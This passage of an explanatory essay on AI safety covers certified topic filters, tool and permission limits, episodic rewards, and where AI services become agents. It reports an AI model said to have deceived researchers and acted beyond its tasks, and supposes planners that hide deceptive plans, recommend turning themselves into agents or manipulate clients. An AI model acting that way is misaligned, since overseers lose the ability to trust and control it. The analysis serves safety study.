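for every prompt x. The proof is short. An answer can pass the test only if L's probability of giving it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's. The chance of producing it on any one try is therefore no higher than that, and T tries can multiply the chance by T at most. The guide never sees the prompt, so nothing a user types can change the right-hand side.

For example, if an answer has ten tokens, k is 2 and T is 1, the general model's probability can be at most four times the guide's per token, on average. If the answer is off the subject and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.04 to the tenth power, or about one in 100 trillion. If the answer is on the subject and the guide gives each token 0.05, the bound is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in 10 million. An on-subject answer to which the general model gives 0.1 per token is within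 that bound, so it is accepted.

In a medical test by Emde and colleagues, the general model was Llama-3-8B and the guide was about a fortieth of its size. They required that the system have at most a one in 100,000 chance of giving any particular answer from a collection of off-topic answers. To meet this bound, the system had to reject 15% of proper medical answers. Its score on a standard set of medical questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a bound of one in 10 billion. The guide could not replace the general model because its own answers were much worse.

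The guarantee limits the chance of each particular off-topic answer, but there are so many of these that it may not limit the chance of getting any off-topic answer. If a trillion off-topic answers each had a bound of one in 10 billion, the bounds would add up to 100, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues noted that adding up the bounds over every forbidden answer is impractical, so they reported the worst single case in their collection.

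Because the guide isn't given the question, it can also accept an answer that suits the subject but not the request. A tax chatbot might tell somebody who asks how often to shower "once a year", because that is a sensible reply to a question about filing a tax report. For the same reason, the method suits services with a limited subject and would do little for a translator. Almost any German sentence could be the translation of something, so a guide given only the German can't distinguish a translation from a chatty reply.

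### Limits on inputs, tools, memory and permissions

Operators can also leave the model as it is and restrict what it can access. If a translation service has no internet connection, no access to other files and no storage between runs, it can't send an email or continue a plan from an earlier run, however capable the model is. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on what the model has learned or how it interprets an instruction, but that software can have bugs.

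Limiting inputs keeps private information out of the system's reach and gives strangers fewer chances to insert instructions. Clearing the memory makes every run start from the same point, provided that the system can't store notes elsewhere. Tools add to what the system knows as well as to what it can do, since a search engine can return facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that operators could make use of this by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

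Permissions need to limit totals as well as single actions. Suppose a company lets a system pay approved suppliers up to €500 at a time. The system could make a hundred payments in one afternoon, totaling €50,000, without breaking the rule. A daily limit of €2,000 would prevent this, but it would also stop the system from paying every bill on a day when the company owed €3,000. Such cases arise more often as the job gets wider, and operators respond by granting broader access. A system that manages a whole company would need permission to do most of the things that make an open-ended agent dangerous.

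An operator can withhold permission for an action by blocking it, or by leaving it possible and telling the system not to take it. The second method relies on the system's behaviour, which developers can't yet count on. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to be much better at handling tasks without human help, in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a report by The Wall Street Journal that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and to act beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. The less often a person checks on a system, the more its boundary depends on technical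 barriers or on the system's own restraint.

Microsoft proposed a rule for such cases in the same month. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft for the company's own models, 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model that can't finish within the rules to fail instead of working around them (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

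Training a model to follow this rule is harder than writing it. Suppose a model scores 1 point for finishing a task, 0 for an honest failure, and −c if reviewers catch it breaking the rules. If reviewers catch one violation in five, breaking the rules to finish scores 0.8 − 0.2c points on average, so c must exceed 4 before honest failure scores better. If they catch one in 50, c must exceed 49, and with a penalty that large, every false accusation teaches the model to avoid legitimate work.

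### Rewards that end with the episode

A time limit can stop a system's work and can also remove its reason for seeking influence. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) gave a mathematical argument for this in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They designed a general learning agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

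In each episode, the agent chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward for that episode and ignores all later rewards. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when its rewards for the episode are already final, so no effect on the outside world can raise the total it is maximising.

Suppose honest work would earn the agent a reward of 0.8 in every episode. It could instead spend today's episode persuading the operator to buy it more computers, which would earn 0.5 today and 1.0 in each of the next hundred episodes. Over all 101 episodes, honest work earns 80.8 and persuasion earns 100.5, so the agent would choose persuasion if it adds up its lifetime rewards, but honest work if it counts only today's reward.

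The design does this without making the agent weak. At first, a human mentor chooses the actions in many episodes, and the agent calls the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it calls the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

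The simple argument has a gap, which the paper also addresses. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and somebody could alter that memory after the episode. An agent might come to believe that the stored number is what counts, which would give it a reason to trick the operator into changing it later. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, nothing the agent had seen would contradict this belief.

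To make such beliefs unlikely, the researchers gave the agent a preference among its world-models, which are its hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards. A world-model starts with less weight the more memory it needs to simulate events during an episode. If each extra unit of memory cuts the weight to a hundredth, a model that needs ten more units starts with 10⁻²⁰ times the weight. Models that treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory, so the agent should come to favour them. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually plans only with models in which influence outside the room brings no reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. The proof relies on these assumptions:

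- The agent's set of hypotheses includes the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. The set has to be enormous to guarantee this, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, calls the design "wildly intractable".
- Any sufficiently accurate world-model that links the current episode's reward to the agent's effects outside the room needs more memory than the true model.
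- No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The designers have made the memory penalty severe enough, though the proof gives no figure for how severe that is.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and the agent could hold mistaken and dangerous beliefs before then.

The assumption about memory is the least certain, and the evidence for it is thin. For each of ten simulated control problems, Cohen and colleagues identified the smallest neural network that had performed better than average. Problems described by two or three numbers needed layers of 8 to 20 neurons, while two problems described by 24 numbers needed layers of 400 and 1,600. This shows that larger environments tend to need larger networks, but it doesn't test whether modelling a room and the world outside takes more memory than modelling the room alone. The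 researchers said they had not settled the question.

Even if every assumption holds, the agent may still manipulate the operator inside the room, because it earns reward for solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues did not think this dangerous, because people could discover the faults later and adjust their procedures. That seems too relaxed for some uses. If somebody builds a bridge from a convincing but faulty design, people may die even though the agent had no goals outside the room.

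Most useful services don't work in sealed rooms. A coding agent with internet access and a two-hour limit can rent servers and use them before anyone scores its work. The proof does not cover this agent because, like the trading system with one afternoon to make a profit, it can gain from outside influence within the episode.

### Combining the methods

Some of these methods make up for each other's weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous facts from a supplied text, but that adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this. No combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker needs a copy of the model to fine-tune it freely, so a developer can block that part of the attack by keeping the model on its own servers.

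| Method | What it bounds | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a subject | A user or search tool supplies the missing facts; it does little against bad tendencies |
| Unlearning | Use of particular knowledge | Further training brings the knowledge back, sometimes by accident |
| Pruning and distillation | Size, and possibly competence | Skills share the same neurons, so unwanted ones can survive |
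| Fine-tuning for one task | Usual behaviour on similar inputs | Other abilities remain, and flawed examples can change behaviour broadly |
| Instructions | Behaviour, while the model follows them | Users find prompts that override them, or the model exceeds its task |
| Certified topic filter | The probability of each off-topic answer | It rejects good answers and can't tell whether an answer fits the question |
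| Limits on inputs, tools, memory and permissions | Reach and side effects | Operators grant too much access, or the enforcing software has gaps |
| Reward only within an episode | The incentive to seek later influence | Outside influence pays off before the episode ends, or the agent misjudges what determines its reward |

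## Where a service becomes an agent

A translator needs few of these limits and an automated company manager would need most of them, so operators want to know when a service starts to behave like the agents that worried Bostrom. Writers have drawn the line in at least five places. All five seem clear enough for a translator and a manager, but most are hard to apply to the systems in between.

Five systems make a fair test of where to draw the line between services and agents. Besides the translator, they are a route planner that lists ways to reach an address, a self-driving car that takes a passenger there, a coding assistant that works on one ticket (a written request for a single repair or feature), and an AI manager that controls a company's bank account and is told to maximise profit. The car and the coding assistant are agents in the broad sense, but only the manager has a goal that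 more money, time and influence would always help it achieve. A line that is useful for safety should separate the manager from the other four.

| Dividing line | Translator | Route planner | Self-driving car | Coding assistant, one ticket | Profit-maximising manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it advise or act? | Returns text | Advises | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Are its time and resources bounded? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each trip | Yes, if the operator sets limits | No |
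| What counts as success? | Its output | Its output | A state of the world | Working software | A state of the world |
| Does it learn in use? | Usually not | Sometimes | Not necessarily | It may keep notes | Not necessarily |
| Does it act without approval? | Yes, in choosing words | No | Yes, in steering | Depends on the operator | Depends on the owner |

### Testing the five lines

Karnofsky distinguishes systems that advise from systems that act, and the car, the coding assistant and the manager all act. Readers disagreed about the car in the comments on *Tools want to become agents*, a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. One said it was clearly an agent. Another asked why adding general intelligence to a driverless car should make it dangerous, if intelligence and goals are independent. The distinction can also misclassify a manager that only makes recommendations. If the directors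 carry out every one, the manager is formally an adviser but runs the company in practice. Similarly, a route planner and a driver who obeys its every instruction together work much like a self-driving car.

Drexler and Shah distinguish services from agents by whether their work is bounded or open-ended. This sorts all five systems correctly, but partly because the descriptions already include the limits. If the owners told the manager to maximise profit for this quarter only, with a budget of €1 million, it would then count as a service. But like the trading system with one afternoon to make a profit, it could do a lot of harm before its time ran out. Drexler himself imagined a system trained by reinforcement learning, with full access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price would fall, then manipulate the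 news or crash a power grid to bring the price down.

Another proposed test is whether a system's success depends on its output or on the state of the world. A translator's score depends on the text, whereas a car succeeds only when the passenger is at the address. This test again groups the car with the manager, and the coding assistant too, because somebody closes the ticket only when the software works. The answer also depends on how the developers scored the system, which users usually can't see. A translator scored on its customers' later spending would count as an agent, though its translations might look the same at first.

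Using learning in use to distinguish agents from services misclassifies systems in both directions. A route planner that remembers a driver's favourite roads and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat both learn in use, but neither threatens anyone. An AI manager built on a fixed model might learn nothing in this sense and still run a company using its notes.

The last line is whether a person approves what the system does. A car can't ask permission for each turn of the wheel, so it counts as an agent by this test too. The manager could submit every payment for a signature and still make all the real decisions, if the person signing can't judge them. Drexler expected people to hand over tactical decisions, such as steering or launching a defensive missile, because machines react faster. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make excellent ones can suggest excellent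 options instead. The passenger chooses the destination but not the steering, and a programmer chooses the ticket but not each line of code, whereas the manager chooses its own goals. Approval is therefore a better test when it concerns goals and large steps than when it concerns every action.

### Planning services

A planning service meets nearly every criterion for a safe, bounded service. It gives advice, finishes in bounded time, returns a document and takes no action until somebody approves. It doesn't need to learn while in use. But the plan it returns can describe anything an agent could do.

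Drexler acknowledged that planning and design systems match the usual description of a dangerous AI, because they have to model the outside world, form plans and talk to people. He proposed dividing the work among separate components. In his sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into technical specifications, and a third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Other systems screen and compare the results before anyone builds anything. None of these components is assigned to improve its own structure or bring about a preferred state of the world.

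Drexler treated medical research the same way. Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* had suggested that a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer might steal resources, build laboratories at the expense of the biosphere or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that developers were unlikely to treat "cure cancer" as a single task. Different systems would develop techniques, run experiments and model biological processes, while funders, regulators and physicians supervised their own parts of the work, as the law already requires in many cases.

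Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, raised a harder version of the problem in the discussion below Shah's summary. Dai asked why being bounded would stop a planning service from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that kills everyone and deceives anybody who might interfere. Dai was imagining a planner whose owner had switched from optimising plans for people to read to optimising them for machines to carry out. If the planner's score counts only the number of people with cancer in twenty years' time, a plan that leaves nobody alive gets a perfect score, and the planner might need only a minute to find it.

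Shah agreed that an earlier answer had been wrong and offered another, in which the instrumental subgoals are "one level up" because they belong to the plan and not to the service that produced it. The planner writes a plan in which somebody else would deceive people or resist being switched off, but it doesn't do those things itself. Shah thought this would make the problem easier to find and fix, and that people could ask for a plan that interprets their request pragmatically instead of literally. Shah couldn't fully explain why the difference mattered so much, and Dai found the reasons hard to follow. They agreed that this was an important crux, and Shah added that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

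Shah's distinction is real, but its value depends on whether anyone can understand the plan. A reviewer would notice an explicit instruction to deceive the regulator, but might miss a drug whose harmful effects appear after ten years. Limits on the planner also don't carry over to the plan, since a program that runs for a minute can propose work that lasts a century. To keep the whole job bounded, the client has to set separate limits for the plan and check that the plan stays within them.

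Dai then asked why nobody would simply connect a plan maker to a program that carries out plans, and connect that to the internet so that it could call on other services. Drexler had argued that a general agent would be more complicated than a collection of services, because all its abilities would have to fit inside one autonomous, self-modifying system, but Dai did not see much complexity in this design.

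Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent. As Shah reads him, Drexler uses that term for a system that developers have trained as a whole, so that all its intelligence serves one long-term goal. The combined system wasn't trained this way, and its goal depends on what someone asks the planner for. People can also check the plan for safety before the executor gets it, by reading it or testing it against a model of what people approve of. An integrated agent might have no separate plan to read and might resist any change to its goal. Shah conceded that this did not clearly solve any major problem.

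So Shah did not deny that people would build such a system, only that it would be the kind of agent Drexler had in mind. People have since built many. A coding assistant with a ticket works out what to change, edits the files, runs the tests and revises its plan when they fail. The gap between plan and action is where Shah's safety checks belong, and it is easy to close. (Competitive pressure to close it is a separate matter.)

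One of Shah's reasons for optimism has held up poorly. In 2019, Shah thought machine learning was good at learning tasks but bad at learning explicit reasoning, and expected services to make up for this with more data and good simulators. Leading language models now commonly write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a service that plans explicitly no longer looks far off.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

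In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose a tool has to find the best plan for reaching some goal with its controller's resources, such as energy, money and social influence. The tool is also one of those resources, and may be the most powerful. For almost any goal, then, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the more capable the tool is, the better this plan becomes.

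The step that turns the tool into an agent may not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could involve copying the tool's software into another machine. The plan could also involve getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would make the tool an agent indirectly. Depending on how developers had set its preferences, the tool might have a reason to hide this part of the plan.

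One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that keeps going, since that would disobey the instruction. The reply was that stopping the current program is different from limiting its later effects, because a tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. Another objection was that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

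A planner can recommend its own conversion into an agent only if the plans it considers include changes to itself. Google Maps searches over roads, and no sequence of roads amounts to "give this program a car". To illustrate how a planner that considers such changes might go wrong, one participant described a machine with two modules, each for a different kind of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, without mentioning that they might need the second module later, so it sells that module on eBay to reduce the cost.

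A general language model that writes business plans can propose anything that people can describe in words, so it may well recommend handing a job to an AI agent, as a human consultant might. Armstrong's argument is persuasive for such planners but weak for planners that choose among roads or circuit layouts. Somebody still has to accept a general planner's recommendation, so it matters a great deal whether the planner benefits from making it persuasive.

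### Scoring advice by its result if followed

If developers score an adviser by overall outcomes, the score depends partly on whether clients take the advice, so the adviser gains by influencing them. To remove this incentive, Drexler proposed scoring each piece of advice by its expected result assuming the client follows it, so that the client's likelihood of following it doesn't affect the score.

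Suppose advice is worth nothing to a client who ignores it. Advice A is worth 10 to a client who follows it, but only 40% of clients do. Advice B is worth 6, and 90% follow it.

| Advice | Value if followed | Share of clients who follow it | Score by result if followed | Score by overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 40% | 10 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| B | 6 | 90% | 6 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 |

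An adviser scored on the result if its advice is followed recommends A, and one scored on the overall result recommends B. Clients gain more from B on average, but the overall score becomes a problem when the adviser can change how many of them follow its advice. If it exaggerates the danger of ignoring A, and 95% of clients then follow A, the overall score for A rises from 4 to 9.5. A's score if followed is still 10, so training on that score doesn't reward the exaggeration.

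Drexler preferred advisers to offer several options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks, because people often have preferences that can't be reduced to a single number. The client then chooses, and the adviser gains nothing by distorting the comparison.

This proposal removes one incentive to manipulate people, but developers could easily implement it badly. The simplest way to estimate how good the results are when advice is followed is to look at the clients who followed it. Suppose some advice is worth 10 to half of clients and 2 to the other half, for an average of 6 if everyone follows it. An adviser that words the advice to discourage the second half from following it raises the average among followers to 10, but the advice is no better and the discouraged clients lose the 2 they would have gained. Developers would instead have to estimate the result if a typical client followed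 the advice, perhaps by assigning advice at random in a trial.

The proposal also doesn't affect what the plan contains. Dai's lethal cure for cancer scores just as well under this rule, because it works if somebody follows it. So does Armstrong's plan to turn the tool into an agent, although the tool no longer gains by hiding what the plan involves. Drexler recognised that clients would still depend on the quality of the options and of their assessment. He also warned that developers competing for customers may train advisers to be appealing instead of right.

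### Testing whether a system would adapt

Other researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to measure it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe may stop the water very well, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

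Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, its chance is 30%. The experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, which reverses the mouse's chances, and let the mouse learn about the change. If it starts going left, the location of the cheese was a reason for its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues developed procedures that use the results of such experiments to work out which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

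Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished software is generally not an agent, because it won't adapt unless somebody retrains it, but the training process is.

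By this test, a self-driving car with fixed software may not be an agent, because it might crash instead of adapting if somebody reversed the steering. A coding assistant probably is one, because it can learn from an error message that a command now works differently and change its approach during the same run. The manager could pass the test for the same reason. The test therefore identifies systems that respond to reasons, but it doesn't separate a manager with unlimited ambitions from an assistant working on one ticket.

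### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of degree. They started from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that people are justified in saying a system has goals when this helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One assumes that the system is pursuing a particular goal with some level of skill, and the other assumes that it chooses at random:

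MEG(π) = max E [ Σ ( log π\*(D | Pa) − log (1 / |dom D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual way of choosing, D is one of its decisions, Pa is the information it has when it makes that decision, and |dom D| is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The policy π\* models something that pursues the goal with a given level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. "Max" means using the level of skill that best predicts the behaviour.

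In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse can see it, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random guess gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

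MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made it act at random more often. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell even for an agent that played perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have reached the larger target and so reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal.

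The measure makes the line between caring about output and caring about the world more exact, because researchers have to specify what the goal concerns. Almost any deterministic system gets the maximum score when the goal concerns its own text, so MacDermott and colleagues thought it uninformative to measure a language model this way. A useful test of a translator would measure how goal-directed it is towards something outside the text, such as its owner's bank balance or the number of servers it has. The score is exactly zero if the system's choices can't affect that thing.

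The researchers also proved that if a system can influence a later outcome only through earlier ones, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier ones. A manager with plans for next year should therefore leave evidence in what it does this week, provided the testers examine everything this week through which it can affect next year.

That condition is hard to meet, and the researchers listed other limitations. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't think to measure the system's real goal. The score can change in new situations. Testers also need to be able to run alternative behaviors in the same environment, and the calculation may take too much computing power for large systems. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, reaching 693 for a thousand choices between two options. A high score is strong evidence that a system is pursuing something, but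 a harmless chess program could also score high.

### Why agents need world models, and why world models need not be agents

Drexler's case for translators depended on the claim that broad knowledge doesn't make a system an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a link in the other direction, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. A world model here is a way to estimate the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given next situation.

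The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a maintenance robot can satisfy its instructions either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. If the robot is good at its job, its choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed. An experimenter who poses enough such either-or tasks can work out the probabilities without looking inside the robot. The error in each estimate is at most

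√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 for one that can handle 501. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate knowledge, however its developers trained it.

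The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to more realistic conditions. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only has to achieve immediate results doesn't need a world model. Even if such an agent chose perfectly, nobody could learn anything about the environment's probabilities from its choices. This fits the idea that short tasks demand less knowledge, though translation is an exception.

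None of this implies the converse, that a system with a world model is an agent. Drexler gave examples of fixed predictors that predict the probable outcome of an action in a given situation, or how much people would approve of an outcome. Better knowledge improves the predictions but does not give the predictor a preference among outcomes. Planning needs a goal as well as a world model. Neither the theorem nor its proof supplies a goal, so the theorem does not contradict Drexler's claim about translators.

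But adding a goal to a predictor can be a small step. A programmer can use a good predictor to evaluate a thousand possible actions, then have the system carry out the one with the best predicted result. Current research makes the step even smaller. Researchers use "world model" for learned simulators and video generators, but also for systems that predict future observations and actions together. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how recent work has blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions. A model that predicts what a competent driver would do next could drive the car itself if its output were connected to the steering wheel.

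### Four dimensions and a legal test

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions instead of looking for a single dividing line. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity is how complicated its goals are, including whether it has to break them into subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it can work.

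These dimensions explain why the self-driving car was so hard to classify. It has a lot of autonomy and efficacy, since it moves a heavy machine through traffic without asking for approval, but its goals are fairly simple and it does only one kind of work. A planning service, by contrast, may handle complex goals in many fields but affect nothing directly until somebody connects an executor, which raises both its efficacy and its autonomy. The manager is high on all four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

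The European Union's AI Act defines one of its main categories, general-purpose AI models, by generality alone. A model belongs in it if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The test uses the amount of computation as a stand-in for generality because regulators can estimate it more easily than they can count a model's abilities.

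The Commission treated the figure as an indication and gave examples of models that fall outside the category despite using more computation than that. One model passes the rough test because it generates text, but it falls outside because it can only transcribe speech, which is a narrow set of tasks. Others play chess or video games, or model the weather. By the same reasoning, a model that could only translate might fall outside the category.

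The legal distinction therefore differs from the one between services and agents. A translation service built on Gemini uses a general-purpose model even though the service only translates, because the legal test concerns what the model can do, not what the operator has set it up to do. A trading program could fall outside the general-purpose category and still be an agent that persistently pursues a goal within its market.

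### What people can decide without a bright line

Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" (CAI stands for comprehensive AI). Elsewhere he wrote that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents either, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge from services working together. He called for more research on the conditions that make a system dangerous, because understanding them better would also reveal more kinds of system that are safe to build. He singled out systems that adapt readily and pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as making money, as a particularly difficult problem.

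The concession weakens any safety argument that relies on the word "service" alone, so a developer can't show that a planner is safe by pointing out that it only gives advice. But the distinction can still be useful. Countries set alcohol limits for drivers even though no particular amount turns a safe driver into a dangerous one, and the limits are usually well below the level at which most drivers would crash. An operator can likewise forbid any system to both write plans and carry them out with more than €10,000, without believing that the risk jumps at that figure.

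People can also tell which way a change moves a system, even if they disagree about where it started. A memory that lasts between runs, a bank account and permission to act without review each make a service more like the manager. An operator could require a safety review for every such change. The changes add up, so each review should cover the whole system, not just the latest addition.

Where to draw the line between a service and an agent depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether last month's test results still apply needs to know whether the system learns in use. A security team mainly needs to know what the system can access, and a client deciding whether to approve a plan mainly needs to know what the plan would do if carried out.

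## Services that create other services

No fixed collection of services can cover every job that people will think of. A parish might want a program that reads eighteenth-century burial registers, or a hospital might want one that detects failing pumps by their sound, and perhaps nobody has built either. People would expect a general agent to take on such a job. Drexler answered that making a service is itself a task, so a collection can include services that make whatever is missing. He equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and proposed that a group of service-creating services could provide that ability.

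His claim that services can be comprehensive depends on these services more than on any others. Without them, the collection would just be a long list of programs with gaps.

### One request from start to finish

Drexler listed the tasks involved in creating a service, from interpreting a request to upgrading the finished product. For example, a tax office that receives 500,000 handwritten forms a year might ask for "something that reads our forms".

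The creating service first has to interpret the request. The office might want a copy of each form in its database, a check of the taxpayer's arithmetic or a search for fraud. The service uses its knowledge of tax offices to judge which meanings are likely, then asks about what it can't infer, such as whether the form reader should guess at an unclear digit or correct a taxpayer's addition. The office replies that it wants an exact copy, mistakes included, and that a clerk should see anything doubtful.

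Next, the creating service proposes a program that takes a picture of one form and returns 40 values, each with a confidence level. The program needs no internet connection, no memory of earlier forms and no permission to change tax records. For training, the office supplies 22,000 old forms that clerks have already typed in, and the creating service sets aside 2,000 of them for testing.

A separate testing service runs the reader on those 2,000 forms, which contain 80,000 values, and finds 400 errors. More than half are sevens that the reader took for ones, so the reader goes back for more training. Another service simulates an attack by writing "enter zero for all income" in one of the boxes, to see whether the reader copies the words or follows them as an instruction.

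The office then installs a fixed version. In April, a monitoring service detects that the reader is passing 9% of values to clerks, up from 2%, because the office changed the form's layout. The creating service trains a new version on the clerks' corrections, the testing service checks it, and the office replaces the old one.

The design step matters most for keeping the reader to its task, because it sets the reader's limits. If the creating service had let the reader write directly to the tax records to save the office some trouble, the office might not have noticed. A creating service sets the limits of everything it makes, so if it tends to set them badly, the same mistake could appear in thousands of services.

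Drexler argued that creating a service for a bounded task is also a bounded task, because designing a system for a given purpose, on given machines and in a reasonably short time, doesn't require open-ended activity in the world. He applied the same reasoning to creating the system that does the designing, and to creating whatever designs that system.

Whether he is right depends partly on when developers finalize the creating service's score. If they score it on the 2,000 test forms, its job ends with the test. If they score it on how long the tax office remains a customer, it would benefit from making the reader hard to replace. Developers can avoid that incentive by treating each upgrade as a new job with its own test.

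### How research could speed itself up

AI development includes both creating services for clients and improving the methods that go into every new system. Drexler gave a short argument that AI will take over the work of improving methods too. He assumed that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will automate and speed them up too, and faster research will produce further advances.

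The conclusion follows, but the argument depends almost entirely on its assumption, which Drexler introduced with the words "by hypothesis". Anyone who expects AI to become able to do every job should also expect it to do AI research, but the argument gives no reason to expect that AI will become able to do every job.

Drexler's more original contribution was to describe how the feedback would work. In the 1960s, I. J. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine and suggested that it could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured a single agent rewriting its own software. Drexler pointed out that AI research is a set of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none requires competence at everything.

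Suppose a research service discovers a way to train networks with half the computation. Developers use the method to train a better chip-designing service, and the resulting chips let the research service run more experiments. The technology has improved and the next improvement will come sooner, but no system has altered itself. Drexler could point to small examples, since by 2017 researchers were using AI to search for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define which options the programs searched.

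He also argued that developers would have systems that are good at building AI before they had dangerous agents, since in the usual story of an AI takeover, an agent becomes good at building AI before it becomes good enough at everything else to seize control. Developers would use these earlier systems to speed up ordinary research, and would gain little by moving the whole process into a single opaque system. This is a good argument if the two kinds of ability arrive far enough apart. It is weaker for language models, which learn programming and persuasion from the same text and may get good at both at about the same time.

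Drexler didn't think human oversight would have to slow this process. He distinguished between participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring it for danger. He argued that only participation delays the work, because people can guide and monitor from outside the research loop. He confined this argument to basic research, such as work on better training methods, which need not affect the world directly. He expected applications like the tax reader to need much more human involvement, because their purpose is to do what a client wants.

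### Why the developer stays separate from the product

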